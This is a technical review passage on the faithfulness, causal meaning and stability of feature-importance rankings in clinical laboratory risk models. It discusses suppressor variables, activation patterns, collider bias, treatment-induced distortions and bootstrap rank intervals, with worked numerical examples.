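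Summary features of the same test predict each other well, so their $R^2$ is high. A maximum can have a large weight and still be nearly dispensable, because a retrained model could get most of the same information from the latest value and the minimum.

Masking can also understate a feature's importance. If a penalty has split the weight between two near-copies, masking one leaves the other in place. *TempShap* (2026), a study of forecasting models, found that removing one input at a time gave a duplicated pair only about half the credit it should have received. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing correlated features together. For a laboratory model, that means masking all the summaries of a test at once, along with any other test calculated from the same measurement, as eGFR is from creatinine.

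### Deletion tests and impossible patients

A deletion test, like the one Kim and colleagues used for DeltaSHAP, checks a whole ranking by removing the top features one after another. If the ranking is faithful, the first few removals should cause most of the change in the prediction. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, also describes a version that removes each feature on its own and checks whether the prediction changes in proportion to that feature's score.

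The result of erasing measurements means little without a control, because removing almost anything can harm a model. *TRIAGE* (2026), which describes a system in which language models write reasons for their risk predictions, includes a good control. For 1,000 patients, it compared erasing the measurements cited in the written reasons with erasing the same number at random. Random erasure hardly changed how the model ranked patients, but erasing all the cited measurements reduced agreement with the original predictions to below chance.

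*Chain-of-Influence* (2025) masks high-, middle- and low-ranked features and compares how much the prediction shifts. In its kidney-disease data, masking the top feature shifted the prediction by 0.51, more than masking lower-ranked ones did. The paper calls this strong evidence that the ranking is faithful to the model, but adds that the result does not establish clinical causes.

The main weakness of these tests is that, like marginal filling, they can create impossible patients. If Patient D's minimum creatinine was 1.5, for example, replacing the maximum with the assumed mean of 0.3 would make the maximum lower than the minimum. Lübberstedt and colleagues' masking has a similar problem. A separate model fills in every missing result before the transformer makes a prediction, so the "present" flag is always on in normal use. Masking turns the flag off, so some of the lost accuracy may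 come from giving the network an input it does not normally receive.

As with Shapley values, patients with impossible combinations of values cause no errors in a plain linear model but can cause large ones in more flexible models. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome from ten features, two of them highly correlated. With linear regression, the features ranked in the correct order, but with random forests and neural networks, the two correlated features ranked above three others with the same true effect, and often above one with a larger effect.

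Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give an extreme example from a regression that includes products of features. The regression predicted a price of $6,000 for a house in an old Boston dataset, but the Shapley value for the property-tax rate alone was $448,000. The calculation had included combinations of features that no real house has, one of which had a predicted price of about minus a million dollars.

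Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, add that a network's response to such inputs depends partly on its random weights before training. Chance can therefore affect both the explanation and the test of it.

Retraining is one way to avoid this problem. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test that removes features from the data and then trains a new model without them. If accuracy falls, those features probably carried useful information. If it doesn't, they may have been useless, or other features may have carried the same information. As with age in the cancer study, the retrained model is also not the one the list is supposed to describe.

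*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) points out another flaw, which is that removing features can itself leak information. For example, if the test blanks creatinine only in patients whose creatinine raised their predicted risk, the retrained model can learn that a blank means high risk. A global list avoids this problem because the test removes the same features from every patient. Retraining can also require a lot of computation, which is why *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) applied ROAR to only two of the explanation methods it compared. A computer can refit a logistic regression on 90 features quickly, so computation is not a reason to skip the test for such a model.

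Another approach is to replace the feature with a realistic value. Borgonovo and colleagues first convert every feature to a bell-shaped scale. They then predict the feature from all the others, shuffle only the part they could not predict, and convert the result back. This keeps the new values close to real data, but the test then measures only the information that no other feature carries. In one of their examples, a feature's true importance falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when its correlation with another feature rises from 0 to 0.9, although its weight in the model stays the same. The factor $1-R^2$ in the retraining formula produces the same kind of reduction. Realistic replacement therefore cannot stand in for masking when the aim is to find out what the model relies on.

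Respecting the correlations does not guarantee possible patients either. Burger created artificial people by adding random noise to five numbers in US census records, such as age, weekly working hours and capital gains. About 73% of them broke a physical rule, for instance by having negative capital gains, whether or not the noise preserved the correlations. Most people have neither capital gains nor capital losses, so noise pushes each of these numbers below zero about half the time. Noise can just as easily push a minimum above a maximum.

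For summary features, the best remedy is again to treat each laboratory test as a unit. For example, one can replace all of a patient's creatinine results with another patient's and recompute the summaries, along with eGFR if the model uses it. The new values may still be inconsistent with other tests, as when healthy creatinine results are paired with the urea nitrogen of someone with failing kidneys. Using creatinine results from a patient whose other results are similar reduces this problem, but it also makes the new creatinine values more like the old ones, so the check again comes closer to measuring only what creatinine adds to the other tests.

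## Checking whether a large weight means a link with the disease

Even a perfectly faithful list describes only the model, but readers usually want to learn about the disease. They infer from a large weight either that the feature is associated with the disease or that changing the feature would change the risk. Each inference can be wrong on its own, and a feature that is associated with the disease may have no causal effect on it, or an effect opposite to the one the association suggests.

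### How the minimum earns a weight of −1

Creatinine depends on muscle as well as kidneys, so healthy people have different baselines. Suppose that a patient's latest value is a personal baseline $B$ plus a change $D$ caused by disease, and that the patient was still healthy at some point in the observation window. Then

$$\text{latest} = B + D, \qquad \text{minimum} = B, \qquad \text{latest} - \text{minimum} = D.$$

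Suppose also that the baseline is unrelated to the disease. The best linear model for $D$ has a weight of +1 on the latest value and −1 on the minimum. The two weights are equally large, although sick and healthy people have the same minimum on average.

Patients A and B from the first section show why the model needs the minimum creatinine. Both had a latest value of 1.5 mg/dL, but Patient A's minimum was 0.9 and Patient B's was 1.4. Only subtracting the minimum from the latest value shows that Patient A is the one getting worse.

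The minimum here is a suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the outcome that gets a weight because it removes noise from another feature. If baselines have a standard deviation of 0.3 mg/dL and changes due to disease have a standard deviation of 0.2 mg/dL, the latest value alone explains 31% of the variance in $D$ and the minimum alone explains none, but together they explain all of it. The weights per standard deviation are 0.36 for the latest value and −0.30 for the minimum, so the minimum would rank a close second in a top-weight list.

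In real data, the minimum may not equal the baseline exactly. If it measures the baseline with an error of 0.1 mg/dL, its weight is still negative, but 0.9 times the size of the latest value's. The problem is more serious if the disease was already under way when the window opened. If the minimum includes a fifth of the change, it equals $B + 0.2D$, and the best weights are +1.25 for the latest value and −1.25 for the minimum. Sicker patients then have higher minimums, but the weight on the minimum is negative, so a reader who took its sign as the direction of the association would get the direction wrong.

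Razavian and colleagues' renal list may contain such a case. Its weight for maximum urea nitrogen is −0.214, although high urea nitrogen is a classic sign of failing kidneys. Patients who later developed kidney failure very probably had higher maximums than the others, and the negative weight probably corrects for something in the other features. Comparing the two groups' average maximums would settle this, but the supplement does not include them.

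### From weights to patterns

The general result comes from brain research. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) were concerned about studies that train a classifier to recognise a mental state from many sensors, then treat its weights as a map of where in the brain that state arises. One of their examples resembles the creatinine case. A classifier that detects the response to a stimulus may subtract the activity before the stimulus from the activity after it. Both periods get large weights, although the earlier one contains no trace of the response.

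A prediction model computes an output from the features, $\hat{s} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$, which in logistic regression is the log-odds without the intercept. The paper's remedy is to turn this around and describe each feature as a multiple of the output plus noise:

$$x_j = a_j\,\hat{s} + \varepsilon_j$$

The multiples $a_j$ are called patterns. If the noise is uncorrelated with the output, there is exactly one solution:

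$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})}, \qquad\text{or, for each feature,}\qquad a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j,\hat{s})}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})}$$

Here $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the features. In the creatinine example, the variances of the latest value and the minimum are 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13 and 0.3² = 0.09, and their covariance is also 0.09. The output is $D$, with a variance of 0.04, so

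$$a = \frac{1}{0.04}\begin{pmatrix}0.13 & 0.09\\ 0.09 & 0.09\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The minimum's pattern is correctly zero. In the variant where the minimum contains a fifth of the disease change, the patterns are 1 and 0.2, so the minimum correctly gets a positive sign. For standardised features, weights and patterns are proportional only if the features are uncorrelated, which summaries of the same test almost never are.

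A suppressor can get a larger weight than the feature it helps. In another example from the same paper, the first of two channels has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the second has a correlation of only 0.04. The best classifier puts twice as much weight on the second channel, which raises the correlation with the class to 0.92.

The researchers also simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels arranged in a square. The signal was in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a strong distractor unrelated to the class was in the upper-left and upper-right corners. They fitted logistic regressions and compared the results with the true map of the signal.

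| | Correlation with the true map |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Patterns, from any of the three models | 0.96 to 0.99 |

All three models put large weights on the upper-right corner, where there was no signal. These weights were so stable across the 100 datasets that a significance test would have found them different from zero. A small p-value therefore does not rule out a suppressor, because its weight really is different from zero. A penalty does not rule one out either. L1 produces a short list, but the list can include a suppressor that improves the model's predictions.

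Patterns also have a weakness, because they depend on how well the model predicts. Suppose a penalty shrinks the minimum's weight from −1 to −0.8. The output then still contains a fifth of the baseline, and the minimum's pattern becomes 0.41 instead of 0. A modeller who wants to know about the disease can avoid this by using the recorded outcomes in place of the output, which amounts to comparing each feature between patients with and without the disease. In an unpenalised linear regression, the two calculations give the same ranking. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, object that using the true outcome explains the task and not the model. They are right, but whether a feature is associated with the disease is a question about the task.

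Either version would add only one column to a published list, which is 90 more numbers per disease for the 2016 models. A feature with a large weight and a value near zero in the new column is probably a suppressor. A feature whose weight and new value have opposite signs needs an explanation before anyone interprets it.

### SHAP, LIME and other methods also credit suppressors

Haufe and colleagues formalize this requirement as the statistical association property, a test for explanation methods. A method has this property if every feature to which it gives a significant non-zero score is associated with the outcome. Such a method may still give a low score to an associated feature that the model does not need.

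Most popular methods fail this check. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for what a range of methods assign to each feature in a problem with one informative feature and one suppressor. The table shows the results of several of these formulas for the creatinine example, assuming an average baseline of 0.9 mg/dL and an average disease change of 0.2 mg/dL.

| Method | Latest | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
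| Weight | +1 | −1 |
| Partial dependence plot (average output if every patient had a given value) | slope of +1 | slope of −1 |
| SHAP with marginal filling, for a patient steady at 1.3 mg/dL | +0.20 | −0.40 |
| Permutation importance (increase in squared error after shuffling) | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Counterfactual (smallest change in inputs that lowers the output by 0.2) | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |
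| M-plot (average output among patients who have a given value) | rises | flat |

LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one patient, approximately reproduces the weights and so has the same problem. Integrated gradients, another method for neural networks, also attributes part of the output to the suppressor. For the patient steady at 1.3 mg/dL, SHAP attributes twice as much to the suppressor as to the informative feature. The counterfactual lowers the output partly by raising the lowest creatinine of the past three years, which no one can do.

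The last two methods in the table succeed because they use information on how the features vary together among real patients. But that information is not enough on its own. SHAP with conditional filling uses it too, and still gives the minimum a share because it also counts what the minimum adds once the latest value is known.

This matters more in practice the more strongly the methods favour suppressors over informative features. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested this on small images with the same corner layout as the 2013 simulation. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, trained linear classifiers, and used the AUC to measure how well each method's scores separated pixels with signal from pixels without it.

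With the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfect, but LIME and permutation importance stayed at around 0.6. SHAP did moderately well, and patterns came close to 1. Permutation importance even scored the signal-only corner lower than the distractor-only corner. These results show that importance scores can mislead even when the model is accurate, but they do not show how common the problem is in laboratory data, because the designers deliberately made the distractor strong.

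The deletion tests from the previous section do not help either. Removing a suppressor makes predictions worse, so a ranking that puts it near the top will pass them.

### Why both sides can be right

Defenders of these methods can reply that the minimum does affect the output. If someone raises the minimum and keeps the latest value fixed, the output falls by exactly that amount, so an explanation that attributed none of the output to the minimum would be wrong about the model.

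Haufe and colleagues question even this. They give an example equivalent to the creatinine model, in which the output is statistically independent of the suppressor, and they doubt whether it makes sense to say that the model "uses" the suppressor. In the creatinine model, the output equals $D$, so patients with high minimums have the same average predicted risk as patients with low ones.

Both observations are true. Typing in a new minimum leaves the latest value fixed, but real patients with higher minimums usually have higher latest values too, and the two effects cancel. The defenders are answering the first of the four questions from the start, what moves the model's output, and the correct answer is the latest value and the minimum. Their critics are answering the second, which tests are associated with the disease, and the correct answer to that is the latest value.

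Haufe and colleagues go further and argue that every common purpose of these explanations, including finding faults in models, requires the statistical association property. That seems too strong, because if a hospital's database starts recording minimums wrongly, predictions will be wrong whether or not the minimum is a suppressor.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues have a stronger argument where readers judge a model by whether its top features look sensible. They describe a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, though the disease is equally common in both. A good model gives sex a weight to subtract this difference. A doctor who sees sex on the list might conclude that it affects the disease, and an auditor might conclude that the model discriminates. Removing sex from the model would make the predictions depend on sex more than before, because nothing would correct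 for the difference in the marker.

### Looking at one feature at a time is not enough

Comparing each feature separately between sick and healthy patients avoids suppressors, but it misses features that are informative only in combination. An example is an outcome that is the product of two independent features, each −1 or +1. The outcome depends on whether the two features have the same sign, so neither is informative alone. Martin and Haufe (2026) give this example in *cc-Shapley* with features that are 0 or 1, but it does not work with those values, because each feature alone is then informative.

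Taking other features into account can create false associations, however, and the paper has a laboratory example. A patient eats breakfast before a glucose test, against the doctor's orders. Glucose in mg/dL is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this invented population, 15% have diabetes and breakfast has nothing to do with it.

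For a patient with a glucose of 130, the formula gives a 99% probability of diabetes if the patient ate 20 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast, 21% after 60 grams and less than 0.1% after 100 grams. This is because a large breakfast explains the high reading without diabetes. Shapley values with conditional filling therefore give carbohydrate a negative effect, which a careless reader could take to mean that big breakfasts protect against diabetes.

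Statisticians call this collider bias. Two unrelated causes, such as breakfast and diabetes, become associated among people with the same value of their common effect, in this case glucose. Similarly, a person's baseline creatinine and the disease both affect the latest creatinine value, so they become associated among people with the same latest value.

A second simulated example uses glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index (BMI) as features. A high BMI on its own is associated with more diabetes, but its effect in the Shapley values is negative because BMI and diabetes both raise the two sugar measurements.

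Martin and Haufe's solution changes how the Shapley calculation treats features whose values are already given. It calculates what would happen if someone set glucose to 130 from outside, rather than looking only at patients who happen to have that value. Setting glucose this way cuts its links to breakfast and diabetes. Carbohydrate's Shapley value is then exactly zero, and BMI's is positive again.

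The calculation requires a diagram of which features affect which, and the diagram generally can't be derived from the data alone. It also assumes that the diagram leaves out no common causes, and it requires two fitted models for every combination of features, which is impossible for 90 features without shortcuts. For a top-weight list, the paper is useful in practice as a warning about sign changes. If a feature has one sign on its own and the opposite sign in the model, the modeller should look for a second feature that both the first feature and the disease affect.

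The corrected values still do not measure effects on the disease. Glucose gets a large positive value because diabetes raises glucose, and giving a healthy person sugar would not cause diabetes.

### Why one model does not give a table of effects

Medical papers often describe the patients in Table 1 and list the adjusted weights from a regression in Table 2. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, warned against treating all the weights in Table 2 as the same kind of effect. Even when the adjustment is right for one feature, the weights of the others may reflect a different kind of effect or have no causal meaning.

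Suppose that high blood sugar damages the kidneys, and that a score for later illness depends on both. In standardised units, raising blood sugar by 1 raises the loss of kidney function by 0.5. The illness score rises by 0.8 for each unit of lost kidney function, and by 0.1 for each unit of blood sugar through other routes, such as damage to the blood vessels. A regression of the score on both features gives these weights:

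- loss of kidney function: 0.8
- blood sugar: 0.1

Raising blood sugar by 1 raises the score by 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, even though its weight is only 0.1, an eighth of the weight on kidney function. Most of this increase comes through the weight on kidney function, because a weight describes a change in one feature while the others stay fixed, and holding kidney function fixed blocks the main route by which blood sugar does harm. Ranking the two weights therefore compares the total effect of kidney function with only the part of blood sugar's effect that doesn't pass through kidney function.

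An unmeasured cause can also reverse the sign of a weight. Suppose the loss of kidney function equals 0.5 times blood sugar plus an inherited weakness that is not in the data. Each unit of that weakness also adds 0.6 directly to the illness score. The regression weights are now 1.4 for the loss of kidney function and −0.2 for blood sugar, although raising blood sugar by one unit still raises the illness score by 0.5. The weight is negative because, among patients with the same loss of kidney function, those with lower blood sugar must have more of the inherited weakness, so low blood sugar appears dangerous.

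Laboratory models are especially prone to this because so many of their features affect each other. The modeller also chose the features and the penalty to predict well, not to make any single weight estimate an effect.

### When good treatment makes a danger look protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known example of a misleading medical model. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One of the models produced readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, although asthma can make pneumonia more dangerous.

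The association was real. Hospitals knew that asthma was dangerous and often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was good enough to bring their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. Invented numbers show how this affects a weight. Say that 10% of patients without asthma die, and that 20% of those with asthma would die under ordinary care but only 5% do in intensive care. A logistic regression with asthma as its only feature gives it a weight of

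$$\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} - \ln\frac{0.10}{0.90} = -0.75.$$

Under ordinary care, the weight would be +0.81. The model is right about patients who receive intensive care, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would take that care away from the patients who needed it most. None of the checks for suppressors would catch this, because patients with asthma really did die less often, so the pattern for asthma would be negative too.

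The most accurate of the 1990s models was a neural network. The researchers decided against using it on patients, because it had probably learned the same relationship and might have learned others that no one could see. Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model, which replaces each weighted feature by a curve:

$$\text{log-odds} = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$$

The computer fits the shape of each curve to the data. Because the curves add up, one can plot each one separately and see how much its feature adds to the log-odds at every value. The plot for asthma showed the lower risk, and a doctor who saw it could remove the term or redraw it.

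For a yes-or-no feature like asthma, a plot shows no more than a signed weight. Curves are more useful for laboratory values, where treatment may begin at a certain level. Suppose doctors start dialysis when creatinine reaches 5 mg/dL, and the risk of death then drops. The curve would rise up to 5 mg/dL and fall above it, while a single weight would average over both parts and probably just be positive.

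Such shapes appear in real data. *Death by Round Numbers*, which applied additive models to four datasets, found sudden jumps in the risk of death near round-number treatment thresholds. On some curves, aggressively treated patients had a lower risk than healthier, untreated patients. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of an intensive-care database collected at one hospital over three decades. The distortions became smaller as care improved, but they were still strong in the risk models. To test whether treatment was the cause, the researchers looked for recorded treatments that matched the changes in risk, and found them.

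A misleading effect can be hard to recognise in a plotted curve. A doctor recognised the asthma effect as wrong because the medical facts were well known, but the same distortion in an obscure blood test might look like a discovery. Even when a doctor spots the distortion, removing the term and refitting the model can shift its effect to related features, such as the use of asthma drugs.

Curves can reflect suppressors, just as weights can, so Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) extended patterns to additive models in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*. In a model of deaths in intensive care, they found a feature with a clear curve but no information about mortality. The model used another feature in the opposite direction to its own association with mortality, like the minimum that contained a fifth of the disease change. A third feature predicted mortality on its own, but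 the model did not use it.

### What a causal claim would need

The first requirement is a specific action whose effect one could measure, such as starting dialysis at a creatinine of 5 instead of 7. "Lowering creatinine" is not specific enough, because recovery, dialysis and muscle loss all lower it, with very different effects on survival.

The researcher then has to identify the features that influence both the decision to act and the outcome, measure them before the action takes place, and adjust for them. The model should leave out consequences of the action, because adjusting for them hides part of the effect, as adjusting for kidney function did with blood sugar. Each action needs its own analysis because these features and consequences can differ between actions. A penalty chosen for accuracy can remove a feature that the model needs to adjust for, because the feature adds little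 to the prediction even though it strongly influences who gets treated.

Methods that search for the smallest change in a patient's values that would lower the predicted risk still require this work. Haufe and colleagues call it irresponsible to apply these methods' recommendations to the disease itself, since the suggested change may involve a suppressor or a mere symptom. They cite a proof that finding changes that work in reality generally requires complete knowledge of the causal system.

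The data also have to include similar patients who received different care. If every pneumonia patient with asthma went to intensive care, no analysis of the records could show how they would have done on an ordinary ward. When doctors' decisions depend on things nobody recorded, such as how ill a patient looked, only a randomised trial can reliably separate the effect of the treatment from the reasons for giving it.

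## Checking whether the list would come out the same again

Even a list that describes its model perfectly can depend on which patients were in the data. With a different 100,000 patients from the same insurer, every weight in the 2016 lists would have changed a little, and features with similar weights could have swapped places. Stability is how little an explanation changes when the sample or random seed changes, or when an equally good model replaces the original. Lists with several summaries of each test are especially likely to be unstable, because those summaries are strongly correlated.

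### Why summaries of one test swap places

Suppose a linear regression uses two standardised features, latest and maximum creatinine, with a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of each estimated weight is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat w)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of patients and $\sigma^2$ is the variance in the outcome that the features do not explain. With a correlation of 0.95, the second factor is 1/0.0975, or about 10. The variance is therefore about ten times as large as for uncorrelated features, and the standard error is 3.2 times as large. It would take ten times as many patients to make up for this. Logistic regression behaves in much the same way. With more than two features, $\rho^2$ becomes the $R^2$ from the formulas for masking and retraining, the share of a feature's variance that the other features can predict.

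The data determine the sum of the two weights much more precisely than their difference, because few patients have a high maximum and a low latest value. The variance of the sum is $\sigma^2/n$ multiplied by $2/(1+\rho)$, which is about 1, and the variance of the difference is $\sigma^2/n$ multiplied by $2/(1-\rho)$, which is 40. If the true weights are 0.30 for the latest value and 0.20 for the maximum, and $\sigma/\sqrt n$ is 0.05, the sum of 0.50 has a standard error of 0.05 and the difference of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.32. The maximum would then rank above the latest value in 38% of samples, compared with 8% if the features were uncorrelated.

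A penalty changes how the weight is divided. In one hypothetical sample of patients, the latest value has a correlation of 0.30 with the outcome and the maximum has a correlation of 0.29. In a second sample, the two correlations are swapped. The table shows the weights that minimise half the mean squared error alone, with 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights added (L1), and with 0.25 times the sum of the squared weights added (L2).

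| | First sample: latest, maximum | Second sample: latest, maximum |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.25, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.25 |
| L1 | 0.20, 0 | 0, 0.20 |
| L2 | 0.13, 0.11 | 0.11, 0.13 |

Moving weight from one feature to the other leaves the sum of the absolute weights, and so the L1 penalty, unchanged. The feature with the slightly higher correlation therefore gets all the weight. With 1,000 patients, the gap between the two correlations has a standard error of about 0.01, so even if the latest value truly has the higher correlation by 0.01, the maximum would get the weight instead in about one sample in six.

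The L2 penalty is smallest when the two weights are equal, so it splits the weight almost evenly. The weights then barely differ between the samples, although their order still flips. Splitting also moves creatinine down the list. Another test's feature with a weight of 0.15 would rank below creatinine in the L1 list but above both creatinine entries in the L2 list.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that a ranking of features cannot be faithful, stable and complete at once when equally good models rely on the features differently. A faithful ranking matches the importance of the features in the model, a stable one is the same for every retrained model, and a complete one has no ties. Suppose one model relies more on the latest value and an equally good one relies more on the maximum. A complete ranking has to put one of these values first, and a stable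 ranking has to put the same value first for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is wrong about one of the models. The researchers also checked the proof by computer and found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

Much of their work concerns models that change with the random seed. A logistic regression with an L2 penalty has one best solution, so refitting it to the same data gives the same list, and the instability comes from which patients are in the data. Two summaries are also rarely exactly equal in importance, so their order would settle with enough patients.

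Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models, averaging each feature's importance, and reporting a tie when the averages don't separate two features. If the importance gap between two features has mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across models, separating them takes $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models by their formula, or 44 when $\Delta$ is $\sigma/4$. The averaged ranking is stable, but it describes what the training procedure tends to produce, and the ranking from the one model a hospital uses may differ.

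### How to run the check

The standard method is the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the patients in the data.

1. Draw patients at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. Include all rows of each patient drawn.
2. Repeat every step that used the data, including the standardisation, any selection of features, the choice of penalty and the fit.
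3. Rank the features by the same rule as in the published list, and record each feature's rank, weight and sign.
4. Do this about 1,000 times.
5. For each feature, report the range that contains the middle 95% of its ranks (the rank interval) and the share of runs in which it reached the top ten.

The first step has to draw patients rather than rows because many datasets contain several rows per patient. In their separate kidney-failure study, Razavian and colleagues started a new one-year window at every measurement of kidney filtration, which gave them 29,937 rows from 5,484 patients. Many of these windows overlap. If each patient's rows were nearly identical, drawing rows would make the standard errors less than half their correct size. The researchers did keep each patient's rows together when they split the data for training and testing.

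The same problem arises when the natural unit is larger than a patient. *Emerging Zoonotic Sporotrichosis in Fortaleza, Brazil*, a study of a fungal infection, resampled whole neighbourhoods or larger areas and kept all the observations in each. It warns that its intervals for accuracy miss part of the variability because it did not refit its models. A bootstrap without refitting could not test whether a top-weight list is stable, because the weights would never change.

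A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original patients, many of them more than once. If the modeller chooses the penalty by cross-validation inside each run, all copies of a patient have to go into the same fold. Otherwise the model is tested on patients it has already seen, and the chosen penalty will be too weak.

More runs give a more precise estimate of how often a feature makes the list. *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission*, a study of patients with diabetes, retrained its model on 100 bootstrap samples and recorded how often each feature reached the top ten. If a feature did so in 80% of 100 runs, that share would have a standard error of 4 percentage points. With 1,000 runs, the standard error would be 1.3 points.

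### What recent clinical studies found

Mondaca Urrutia, Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers*, ran this check on an L2-penalized logistic regression. The model uses 20 features to predict slow walking, weak grip or poor balance in 1,961 Mexican adults with an average age of 62. They refitted it 1,000 times and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value.

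| Feature | Rank in the full data | 95% rank interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 1–1 |
| Sex | 2 | 2–7 |
| Height | 3 | 2–6 |
| C-reactive protein | 6 | 2–9 |
| Body mass index | 12 | 8–20 |

Age came first almost every time, while body mass index could rank anywhere from 8th to last. The model also contained weight, height, waist and hip measurements, and the product of body mass index and age, so importance credited to body mass index in one run could go to these features in another. Importance values in the lower half of the list were also small and close together, so a slight change could move a feature many places. It therefore helps to publish an interval for the importance itself beside the rank interval.

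The sample was larger than the 1,331 people that a standard formula requires for a model with 20 features. The predictions were also stable. A typical participant's predicted risk differed by about 2.5 percentage points between a refitted model and the original. A list may therefore be unstable even when there is enough data for stable predictions.

Mondaca Urrutia and colleagues also compared the rankings from 50 cross-validation models. Agreement was 0.95, where 1 is perfect. This is compatible with an interval of 8 to 20 because agreement between folds is a much weaker test than the bootstrap. Each model was trained on nine tenths of the same people, so any two training sets from one round of ten share 89% of their members. Compared with independent samples, weights vary only about a third as much between such sets, or about half as much with five folds.

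In *An Interpretable Fuzzy Distance-Based Ensemble Framework with SHAP Analysis*, Syed, Taha and colleagues (2026) predicted diabetes in two public datasets and compared the order of the top five features across five folds. They report average rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.88. With five features, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation between two lists from 1 to 0.8, so an average of 0.92 would result if four folds agreed completely and the fifth had one such swap. Glucose and body mass index took the first two places in every fold, which is believable for diabetes, but the test was very unlikely to show poor agreement.

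Some very small studies report near-perfect stability. Coppola, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia*, studied 206 children, of whom 42 needed oxygen. The five leading features stayed in the top five in 98 to 100 of 100 bootstrap samples. The paper describes drawing each sample and computing SHAP values for the best model, but does not clearly state whether the researchers refitted it. If they did not, the check shows only that averaging SHAP values over slightly different groups of children gives similar results. They had also selected the features beforehand, partly by their association with the outcome, so weaker competitors may already have been removed. A feature that always stays in the top five may still move between first and fifth place.

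*Development and internal validation of a post-retrieval machine learning models*, a study of a complication of fertility treatment, calls a feature's stability "high" if the feature ranks in the top three in at least 80% of 1,000 resamples. A fixed threshold like this is useful, but the study drew its resamples from the test set and refitted the model on them, so the result describes models trained on the test patients, not the model trained on the main data.

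A list can also be stable when the model predicts poorly. *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports models for 88 patients after hip-fracture surgery, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.67. In the models of daily functioning, haemoglobin and age were among the top five features in at least 86% of 50 cross-validation splits, and in one of these models urea nitrogen was among them in 98%. For pain relief, where no AUC was above 0.57, bone density, platelet count, sodium and age consistently ranked highest, and the paper presents bone density and platelets as robust correlates of pain reduction. A simpler explanation is that each training set contained four fifths of the same 88 people, so a chance pattern in those people would appear in nearly every split.

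These checks all resample a single dataset, so they cannot show whether the list would be the same at another hospital, where laboratory equipment or habits of recording diagnoses may differ. They also keep the feature definitions fixed. For a laboratory history, it would be worth repeating the whole procedure with features built from a 24-month window, or with a different rule for "increasing".

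### Equally accurate models with different lists

Suppose one model gives the latest creatinine a weight of 0.35 and the maximum a weight of 0.15, and another model swaps these weights. The two models then put different creatinine features first. But if the features have a correlation of 0.95, the log-odds from the two models typically differ by only 0.06, which is the difference between a risk of 10.0% and one of 10.6%. That difference is too small to tell from the AUC which model is better.

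In *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Matijevic and Yau (2026) trained neural networks on bootstrap samples of the Framingham heart study, using six features from 4,434 people. Systolic and diastolic blood pressure were the two most important features in one network but ranked at the bottom in some others. Averaging the networks gave stable predictions, but no single list described how the average used its inputs.

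Their solution is to train one network with a penalty for departing from the predictions of the bootstrap networks. Its AUC was about the same as an ordinary network's, and its predictions were closer to the middle of the bootstrap range. But in a dataset of 9,103 seriously ill patients, the SHAP values of the two networks had a rank correlation of only 0.53. A single network gives the hospital a single list, but Matijevic and Yau did not test whether repeating their whole procedure on new patients would produce the same list.

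Different types of model can also disagree about which features matter most. In the hip-fracture study, platelet count was among the top five features for predicting daily functioning in 90% of splits with boosted trees, but in only 32% with random forests. The AUCs were 0.62 for boosted trees and 0.60 for random forests. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two methods divide importance between correlated features differently. With so few patients, a reader has no good reason to prefer either list.

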